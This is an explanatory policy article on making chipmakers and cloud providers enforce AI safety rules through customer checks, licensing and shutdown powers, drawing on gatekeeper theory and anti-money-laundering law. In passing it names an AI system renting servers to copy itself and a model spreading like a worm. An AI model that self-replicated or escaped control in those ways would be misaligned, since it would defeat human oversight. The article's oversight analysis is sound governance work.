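# Hyperscalers and chipmakers as enforcers of AI safety requirements

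## Compute owners and the idea of a gatekeeper

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. A few firms make these chips or own these data centres. Some researchers, executives and lawmakers have proposed that those firms help enforce safety requirements on the AI developers that depend on them. The owner of a data centre would check who its customers are, demand proof of their safety and security work, and withhold computing power from any that fail these checks. Legal scholars call such a company a gatekeeper, meaning a private party that can prevent others' misconduct by withholding a service they need.

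Several kinds of company could play this part. Foundries make chips that other firms design; the largest is TSMC, in Taiwan. Chip vendors, such as Nvidia and AMD, design and sell AI chips. Compute providers run data centres, whose processing power they rent out or supply to their own AI teams. The largest compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. The term "compute owner" covers foundries, chip vendors and compute providers. The customers that matter most for safety are frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest level of capability.

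### What a training run is

To train a model, a developer chooses its general design and collects a large amount of data. Chips then process the data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called "weights", to improve its predictions. This job is called a training run. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform, which grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over the same data. Running the finished model, for instance to answer users' queries, is called inference. Both kinds of job are called workloads.

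Developers pay for larger training runs because larger runs have reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Most of that growth came from buying more chips, since chips improved far more slowly.

But a rule that applies only to the final training run would not cover most of a developer's computing. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. In 2025 the company split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went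 to experiments rather than final training runs.

### The chain from foundry to developer

The supply chain is narrowest at the start. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC depends on them. TSMC took 70.4% of foundry revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and Samsung, in second place, took 7.1%, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every kind, but TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

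TSMC has competitors at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung each brought a 2-nanometre-generation chip to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, although these were processors for laptops and phones. But TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes continued supply constraints in the advanced processes that AI chips need, so a chip designer that TSMC turned away would struggle to find another manufacturer quickly.

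Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. Stanford HAI puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia's lead may be shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chip, the TPU, reached about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter.

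Ownership of the installed chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the wider rental market, which includes ordinary business computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together account for 67% of spending, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These add up to about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world total, though the margins of error are wide (DeepMind's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million). The other two thirds goes to workloads that a frontier safety rule currently has no reason to cover, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use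 most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic will rapidly increase their share.

Google designs chips, trains frontier models and runs a cloud business, so it does not fit a supply chain in which a different company fills each role. Epoch AI found that it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A duty to check customers would therefore require Google to inspect an outside company when it serves Anthropic, and part of its own corporate group when it serves DeepMind. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts in-house supply as compute provision because an AI company could otherwise escape the rules by labelling its usage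 internal.

Control also trades off against knowledge along the supply chain. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips but cannot see what anyone later runs on them. A compute provider knows the customer's name, bills and usage, but a customer it refuses can try another provider.

### Why compute is easier to police than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base the case for governing AI through compute on four properties: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated in few hands.

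Larger computing clusters are easier to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building around it needs permits, a power connection and perhaps billions of dollars. Satellite images show most such sites, though an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. But images don't show whether a data centre is training a frontier model or serving web pages. A government needs the owner's records to learn that, which is the practical reason for bringing compute providers into the scheme.

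Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. Published data and algorithms lack this property because anyone can copy them for free. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, and the arithmetic is simple enough to write into law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at the limit would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a reportable run at full theoretical speed. Real runs take longer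 because they fall short of that speed.

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
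| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The last column shows the limit of the approach. Training a frontier model takes a vast cluster, but one copy of the trained model may run on a few dozen chips, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run it almost unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate development as well as use, because models are much harder to control once copies spread.

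The amount of compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), thanks to more careful selection of training data. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and name small specialised models with dangerous capabilities as a risk that compute controls would miss. Control over compute therefore works fairly well for reaching the few companies at the frontier, but poorly for reaching developers who follow them at lower cost.

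### Kraakman's four conditions

That a company can withhold compute does not settle whether the law should make it do so. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out the general question long before anyone asked it about AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud were a leading case. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the test that Kraakman proposed. Compelled gatekeeping makes sense under four conditions:

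1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private incentives for the gatekeeper to intervene are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighed the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest customers who face delay and intrusion.

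Direct penalties may work better on AI developers than advocates of compute controls tend to assume. The leading frontier developers are large companies with known addresses, and a regulator can fine or sue them without help from their compute providers. The case for making compute owners gatekeepers is stronger with criminals or hostile states that have stolen a model, because legal penalties constrain them less. It is also stronger with the big developers if one believes that a single failure could do more damage than any company could pay for, because a fine after the event would come too late. Much of the disagreement about compute gatekeeping is about whether a failure could be that damaging.

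Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A compute provider, however, earns rental income from the training run it would have to stop, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. This income is a good reason to think that providers will not act unprompted, which supports a legal duty, but an equally good reason to doubt that they would carry out that duty diligently.

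A gatekeeper's reliability also depends on where else a refused customer can get compute. Owners outside the top five hold nearly 30% of AI compute, and some of it is beyond the reach of American or European law. But customers who need a lot of compute in one place have fewer alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

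Heim and colleagues judge that providers can probably establish the type and size of a workload from data they already hold. To confirm whether a developer ran a particular safety evaluation, providers would currently have to look into its code and data. In Kraakman's vocabulary for gatekeepers, as Zittrain explains it, a "whistleblower" alerts the authorities, a "bouncer" turns away parties who fail a simple test, and a "chaperone" monitors and influences a client over a long relationship. A bouncer can check a name against a list, but judging whether a model is safe to train would take a chaperone who understood AI safety.

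Experience in finance gives reason for caution even where the conditions seem to hold. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, that they depend financially on the clients they monitor, and that when several act on one transaction, their work leaves gaps and overlaps. The law review article *Multiple Gatekeepers* treats the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a business deal as an interdependent web. The foundry, chip vendor and compute provider behind a training run might form a similar web, with each tempted to assume that someone else has checked. By Tuch's demanding standard, gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, together with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives.

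### Where the enforcer's authority comes from

Political scientists approach the same arrangement from the regulator's side. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual model of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules for a target. The regulator works through the intermediary because the intermediary has operational capacity, expertise, independence or legitimacy that the regulator lacks. In the AI case, the government would be the regulator, the compute owner the intermediary and the frontier developer the target.

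Compute providers score unevenly on that list. Their operational capacity is excellent, since they control the machines. They know a great deal about data centres but not necessarily about the dangers of a model. Their weak point is independence, because the AI developers they would police are their customers. Heim and colleagues want providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers. They point out that governments already use private intermediaries in this way, requiring airlines to verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and giving banks comparable duties against money laundering.

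Statutes and regulations specify whom airlines and banks must check and when they must refuse service. The state can punish a company that fails to comply, and a customer who thinks the rule is unlawful can challenge it in court. Compute providers already have some legal duties of this kind, such as reporting child sexual abuse material.

A contract is a different source of authority. As a condition of service, the customer agrees that the provider may inspect or suspend its account. The provider then decides whether to use that right, and it can overlook a breach by a valuable customer. The law can strengthen such terms. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of firms as public enforcers, describes rules that require companies to write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties and to pressure or punish violators, so that the companies use their contracts to carry out a public duty.

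A chip vendor or compute provider can use its own discretion to turn away a customer, without relying on a statute or contract clause, as long as it stays within competition law and similar rules. It need not give reasons or treat like cases alike, and nobody can force it to act. Discretion can also bring liability. Zittrain recounts how a New York court in 1995 held the online service Prodigy to the strict standard of a publisher because it screened its users' messages. CompuServe, which another court had treated as a passive conduit, had escaped liability in 1991. Until Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute in 1996, a company that tried to police its service was worse off in law than one that did nothing.

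Who fills each role in the three-party model depends on the source of authority. Under a legal duty, the government writes the rule and the compute owner applies it. When the compute owner acts under a contract term it wrote itself, or at its own discretion, it does both. When Google supplies chips to its own laboratory and no law is in force, Google is the regulator, the intermediary and the target.

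## Proposals to make access to compute conditional on safety

Some proposals would only have data centre operators record who their largest customers are. Others would have them demand a government licence or proof of safety work, and cut off any customer that has neither.

### Licensed data centres and customer checks

In its May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license the most capable AI models and the data centres that train and run them. To get a licence, a developer would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the model's dangers, and have experts inside and outside the company test it before release. The data centre operator would need a separate licence, which would depend on its cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly on its compliance with export controls.

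Microsoft took the phrase "know your customer" from banking law, where it means that banks must verify who their clients are, and extended it in three ways. Developers would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres. Operators would have to know the customers who access a model, at least for sensitive uses. Labels would let the public know which content was AI-generated.

Microsoft's plan would address safety through licensing. Operators would help the regulator confirm that a developer held the right licences, and might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, but they would not judge the model. They would have a more active role where AI controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, because they would have to be able to step in if the application's own controls failed. The plan depends on operators refusing developers that have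 no licence, but Microsoft left that duty implicit.

The plan also suited Microsoft commercially, because strict security standards favour companies that already meet them and "know the cloud" would send developers to those companies. Microsoft responded that an operator need not be a hyperscaler to qualify, and that developers could build their own licensed data centres.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks only on customers using about as much compute as the largest models of the day had needed. The paper puts the cost of training one of these models, GPT-4, at $50 million. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out the number of operations from a customer's bill without looking at its data. They would establish who owned and ran the customer, ask what the compute was for, report high-risk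 cases to the government, and refuse anyone the government had barred.

Egan and Heim included customers' safety practices only as a possible extension of their proposal. Leading AI companies had recently made voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House. If the government made those commitments binding, Egan and Heim suggested, providers could seek confirmation that a customer had adopted safe development practices and cybersecurity standards before giving it access. They did not specify what would count as confirmation. They also supported identity checks partly because an AI system trying to rent machines on which to copy itself would have to pass as a legitimate legal entity.

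Egan and Heim mention a proposal from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection. He wanted the US to reserve its most advanced chips for buyers that agreed to minimum standards. Egan and Heim preferred to put conditions on cloud access rather than chip sales, because a provider can suspend a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

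### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues set out the fullest version of the idea in March 2024 and assessed how far providers could perform each of their four roles with existing technology.

| Role | What the provider would do | Example | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the models and data on its machines | Stop thieves from copying a model's weights | Good against opportunistic attackers, but not against expert and persistent ones |
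| Record keeper | Keep high-level data on customers and their usage | Help investigators trace a harmful system to the company that built it | High; providers already keep such records |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and what they report about their workloads | Confirm that a model in use has the licence it needs | Likely for identity and for the size and broad type of a workload, but not for details of code or data |
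| Enforcer | Restrict or cut off compute | Refuse to run an unlicensed model, or disable one that spreads like a computer worm | High for a whole account, but not for a single model unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data |

If the law required developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, a compute provider would ask for proof of that notice before releasing the compute. If a customer said it planned to train several small models instead of one large one, the provider would check that the customer's usage matched this plan and flag any mismatch. While the regulator investigated, the provider could slow or limit the workload, much as a bank holds a suspicious transfer.

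Both examples of enforcement in the last row of the table concern a particular model, but a provider that does not inspect its customer's code can act only against the customer's account. Stopping one model from a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore mean cutting off millions of users.

Heim and colleagues also found that American law gave providers very little enforcement authority. Under Executive Order 14110 and a draft rule that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, the government could order a provider to cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. But no explicit authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and these powers did not cover domestic developers. Heim and colleagues called for formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given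 scale, official channels and a clear division of authority between providers and regulators, and a right of appeal for customers.

They call their proposal a conceptual model rather than a policy ready to implement, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. It mainly addresses the risks of large-scale training and deployment, and would become less effective if developers learned to build dangerous systems with less compute. Customers might disguise their workloads or split them between providers. If one country acted alone, some customers and providers would move elsewhere. Compliance costs could also keep small providers out of the market and so strengthen the hyperscalers.

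Heim and colleagues' most damaging admission is that a company that trains models in its own data centres, as Google, Meta and SpaceX do, has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely. Such a company is both provider and developer, and it gains from rapid progress in both roles. For these cases they suggest whistleblower schemes, rules like those that keep banks sound, or direct inspection by the regulator. Under direct inspection, the government would regulate the developer without an intermediary.

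### California's computing-cluster duties

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, which contained a modest version of these ideas. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. Most of its duties fell on developers. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

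A separate section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which meant a set of machines on a fast network that could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check before each further use on that scale;
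- log the internet addresses and times of the customer's access;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

An analysis for the California State Assembly described these as "know your customer" requirements, and the section required little more. The operator did not have to read the developer's safety protocol, ask whether one existed, or turn any customer away. It had to tell the state about a large training run only if the attorney general asked. It also had to be able to carry out a shutdown, but the section did not say when it should do so.

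Because of the size threshold, an operator could also have hosted the training of a covered model without owing any of these duties. A cluster with a quarter of the threshold capacity could complete 10^26 operations in about 46 days at full theoretical speed, or in just under four months at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Heim and colleagues noticed the same problem in Executive Order 14110, which used the same capacity figure for its reporting rule. The duties also arose only when a "customer" used the cluster, so a company training on its own machines would probably have escaped them, though it would still have had to comply as a developer.

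The civil penalties for operators were small, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A $50,000 penalty is 0.05% of the price of a $100 million training run. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million on the same run, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an injunction against either an operator or a developer, but the penalties alone would hardly have persuaded an operator to risk losing a large customer.

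Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models. That objection applies to every scheme that imposes duties based on the size of a training run, including those of Egan and Heim and of Heim and colleagues. It is a better argument for adding other safeguards than for leaving the largest models unregulated.

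### Who has duties under current laws and bills

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which drew on the recommendations of an expert group he had set up. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes transparency reports from developers, a state office to receive reports of serious incidents, and periodic advice on updating the law's scope. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's duties on cluster operators but kept its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that, according to the Economic Security Project (2025), would widen access to the resources for AI development.

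In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 as transparency legislation. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which supported all three. He writes that such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report critical incidents. As he describes them, the laws give compute providers no role.

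Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough, and wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly. The proposal assigns duties to developers, testers and the government, but not to compute providers or chip vendors. The government's blocking power also covers only a model's release, although refusing compute would matter most during training. Amodei accepts that harsher measures may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

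The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, follows the same pattern. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the FRONTIER Act's requirements rise with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks and model cards, which are published descriptions of a model and its testing. Obernolte also lists independent evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents.

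All of these duties fall on developers. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praises the bill's narrow focus, saying it concerns only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". As its sponsors describe it, the bill would not make compute owners gatekeepers. It may not become law soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

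### What changes if compute owners have no duties

A law that binds only developers still binds compute owners that also develop models. Google would have to comply with such a law for the models it trains, but would have no obligations under it when Anthropic trained a model on Google's chips.

This omission is hardest to defend when it comes to security. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their model weights largely on other companies' machines, so a thief could steal them by breaching the compute provider. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that the White House cybersecurity commitments would work only if compute providers carried them out as well. If a law covered only developers, they would have to obtain that protection by contract. Anthropic can probably insist on good terms from Amazon or Google, but a smaller developer might have to accept whatever the provider offers.

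Amodei's testing requirement starts at a compute threshold, and without a provider's records a regulator would depend largely on the developer's own count of its compute. Those records matter less for the FRONTIER Act because, according to Franklin, its coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development. An auditor can check that figure in the company's accounts.

A developer unknown to the regulator would pose a bigger problem, since nobody would have to report that a new customer had rented enough chips for a frontier training run. And if a developer ignored an order to withdraw a model, or lost control of it, the provider might well switch off the machines voluntarily, but the government would need some other legal power to force it to.

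### Deputies or direct regulation

Advocates of deputising compute providers distrust self-reporting by AI companies. Heim and colleagues argue that these companies have growing incentives to obscure their activities, and that regulators lack practical ways to catch them. A provider's usage records give regulators evidence that does not come from the developer. The regulator could request checks only when it had grounds for suspicion, as a tax authority selects returns to audit. Heim and colleagues add that each provider usually serves several AI companies and can identify the largest users from its own data, so the regulator would not have to search for them. The provider can also act immediately if something goes wrong.

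The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and Amodei would regulate developers directly, though they do not argue against these proposals. The structure of the industry gives them good reason. Banks are useful enforcers because the government can reach many millions of customers through thousands of banks. By contrast, a regulator that supervised OpenAI and Anthropic through their compute providers would have to deal with six companies to watch two. The other leading American developers mostly own their data centres, so the regulator would have to inspect them directly anyway.

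Direct regulation also leaves the technical judgement to specialist testers, who can examine the model itself. In the example of the training notice, the provider only asks for a document that a compliant developer has already given the regulator, so the check helps only if the developer has failed to give notice or has lied about what it is training.

The value of providers' help depends on how many developers a regulator has to watch. There are few today, but Egan and Heim expected the number above a fixed threshold to rise as training runs grew. A regulator could raise the threshold to limit that number, but it would stop watching models that had counted as dangerous a few years earlier. If it kept the threshold fixed, it would have to watch more companies that it knew less well, and providers' help would become more valuable.

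Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a complement to rules for developers, so a legislature could adopt both. The regulator would license or test, and the provider would check the customer's certificate and obey an order to stop. In Kraakman's terms, the provider would be a bouncer, not a chaperone. SB 1047 contained only part of this arrangement, since it required operators to have an off switch but created no certificate for them to check. Amodei's plan would produce outside test results that a provider could ask to see before running a model for the public, but it would not require providers to ask.

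## Customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering law

US banks have had to help the government find criminal money since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the Patriot Act of 2001 added to their duties. Egan and Heim used these rules as the model for their checks on compute customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud companies.

### What a bank has to do

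A bank's duties begin before it opens an account and continue after it closes one.

1. Identify the customer. The bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and checks them against documents or databases.
2. Find the beneficial owner. If the customer is a company, the bank asks who owns at least 25% of it and who controls it.
3. Rate the risk. A business that handles a lot of cash gets closer scrutiny than someone who pays in a monthly salary.
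4. Monitor the account. Software flags payments that don't fit the customer's usual business, and staff look into them.
5. Report suspicion. The bank files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, known as FinCEN. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not.
6. Keep the report secret. Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about it, since a launderer who knew would move the money.
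7. Keep the records, generally for five years.

Because customers might sue a bank that reported them wrongly, federal law gives banks a safe harbour from civil liability to the customer for making a report. A bank that fails to report has no such protection, so a bank that is unsure has a strong incentive to file.

These duties had little effect until the government punished banks that ignored them. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Customers adapted by splitting large sums into several deposits below $10,000, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime in itself.

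### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had most of these procedures on paper. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Senior executives had imposed what staff called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not grow even as profits and risks increased. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new patterns for its monitoring software to look for.

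Three laundering networks together moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its huge cash deposits. Another recruited five employees, who issued dozens of cash cards that the launderers used to withdraw the money in Colombia. The bank also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and allowed more than $5 billion of transactions in accounts it had already decided to close.

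The criminal penalty was almost $1.9 billion. FinCEN's settlement was $1.3 billion, its largest ever with a bank that takes deposits, according to Westfair Online. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea* reports that the penalties totalled $3 billion and that the authorities capped the bank's assets. The total is more than four times the amount the three networks moved. By contrast, California's SB 1047 would have fined the operator of a computing cluster at most $50,000 for a first violation.

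Federal regulators and TD Bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, but it still took about a decade to reach a guilty plea. Bank supervision is long established and well staffed, so a new office overseeing compute providers would probably be slower to notice that a provider was not carrying out its stated checks. It would also have less time, because a large training run takes months at most.

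### What the banking rules achieve

Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million and funding for 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim, or about one employee for every 13,000 reports. FinCEN cannot investigate that many, so most reports go into a database, where they may be useful if an investigator later searches for a name.

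Banks bear most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in a high figure. But even a quarter of the American figure would be more than forty times FinCEN's budget.

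The sums recovered look small by comparison. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. That figure is old, and nobody knows how much criminal money there is. It also leaves out some of the rules' benefits, since bank records help to convict people whose money is gone, and the rules presumably make laundering more expensive. Even so, it is hard to call these results a success.

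A low interception rate would also matter more for AI. Society survives when 99% of dirty money gets through because the harm is spread over millions of payments. If a single unsafe model could cause a catastrophe, customer checks would have to catch almost every one. But a frontier training run is far easier to spot than a criminal payment, which banks often miss partly because it looks like a legal one.

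The rules also hurt some honest customers. A bank that earns little from a customer, and fears a large penalty if the customer turns out to be a criminal, may close the account without looking further. When banks drop whole classes of customer in this way, regulators call it de-risking. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on the subject named money transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places and small foreign banks among those affected. De-risking can defeat its own purpose, because customers without a bank turn to cash and informal channels that no bank monitors. (Banks also close accounts under informal government pressure, which is a separate problem.)

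Compute providers would face similar incentives. A foreign start-up or a small reseller brings in little revenue and takes effort to check, so a cautious provider might turn it away. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on compute, and its providers would try very hard to keep its business. De-risking would therefore mostly remove customers too small to train a frontier model.

Customer checks can also take on new purposes. Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) describes Executive Order 14406, which directs the Treasury to propose stronger checks. One aim is to let banks ask about a customer's immigration status and right to work where this bears on the risk of illicit activity.

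### Egan and Heim's version for compute

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would warn a customer when its chip-hours reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the compute threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or clearly more than the threshold. Customers on that scale also tend to reserve thousands of chips in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would usually know about them before training began.

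Chip-hours are an imperfect measure, however, because developers make many trial runs. Egan and Heim note that total use may be two to four times the amount needed for the final model. A provider that added up all the hours could therefore count a customer as over the threshold even if none of its models exceeded it.

The identity checks closely follow those used by banks. A company would supply proof of incorporation and a list of its directors. It would also give the nationality, home address and identity number of its key staff and beneficial owners. The provider would then check this information against government registers. Most companies have the information ready because their banks ask for it.

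Shell companies could still hide the real owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, so the register is now of little use against domestic shell companies.

Where relevant, a provider would also investigate sublessors, which are companies that rent compute and then rent it out again. Otherwise it might check a respectable broker thoroughly without learning who was training the model.

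Egan and Heim suggest several red flags that could put a customer in a "high-risk" category, which the provider would have to report to the government:

- the customer is on a US sanctions or export blacklist;
- its owners, directors or internet addresses have strong links to a country of concern;
- large amounts of data flow between it and such a country;
- the source of its money is unclear;
- it wants far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

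A bank's compliance officer would recognise nearly all of these. Only the last is specific to AI, and it could flag OpenAI or Anthropic whenever either started on a much larger model. None of them concerns how carefully the customer develops or tests its models. A provider would also watch for use that did not match the customer's stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer that had said it would only run finished models. How reliably a provider can distinguish training a model from running one is a technical question.

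A developer could do the equivalent of structuring by dividing a large project into pieces below the threshold and placing them with different providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this. One method, private set intersection, lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. US regulators have said that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and a statute protects banks that share suspicions about money laundering. Splitting a training run also makes it less efficient, since the chips work best when fast connections link them in one place.

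Egan and Heim's list of requirements includes neither a safe harbour for providers nor a duty of secrecy. The safe harbour seems essential, because a provider that wrongly reported a customer worth billions could expect a very expensive lawsuit. The case for secrecy is weaker. If a provider suspects that someone is training a model under a false name, a warning would help the suspect escape. But if a known developer has merely neglected a safety requirement, the regulator would normally want the developer to find out quickly and fix the problem.

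### The cloud identification rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, was much broader than Egan and Heim's. It combined instructions from two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers for their attacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added foreign customers who train large AI models.

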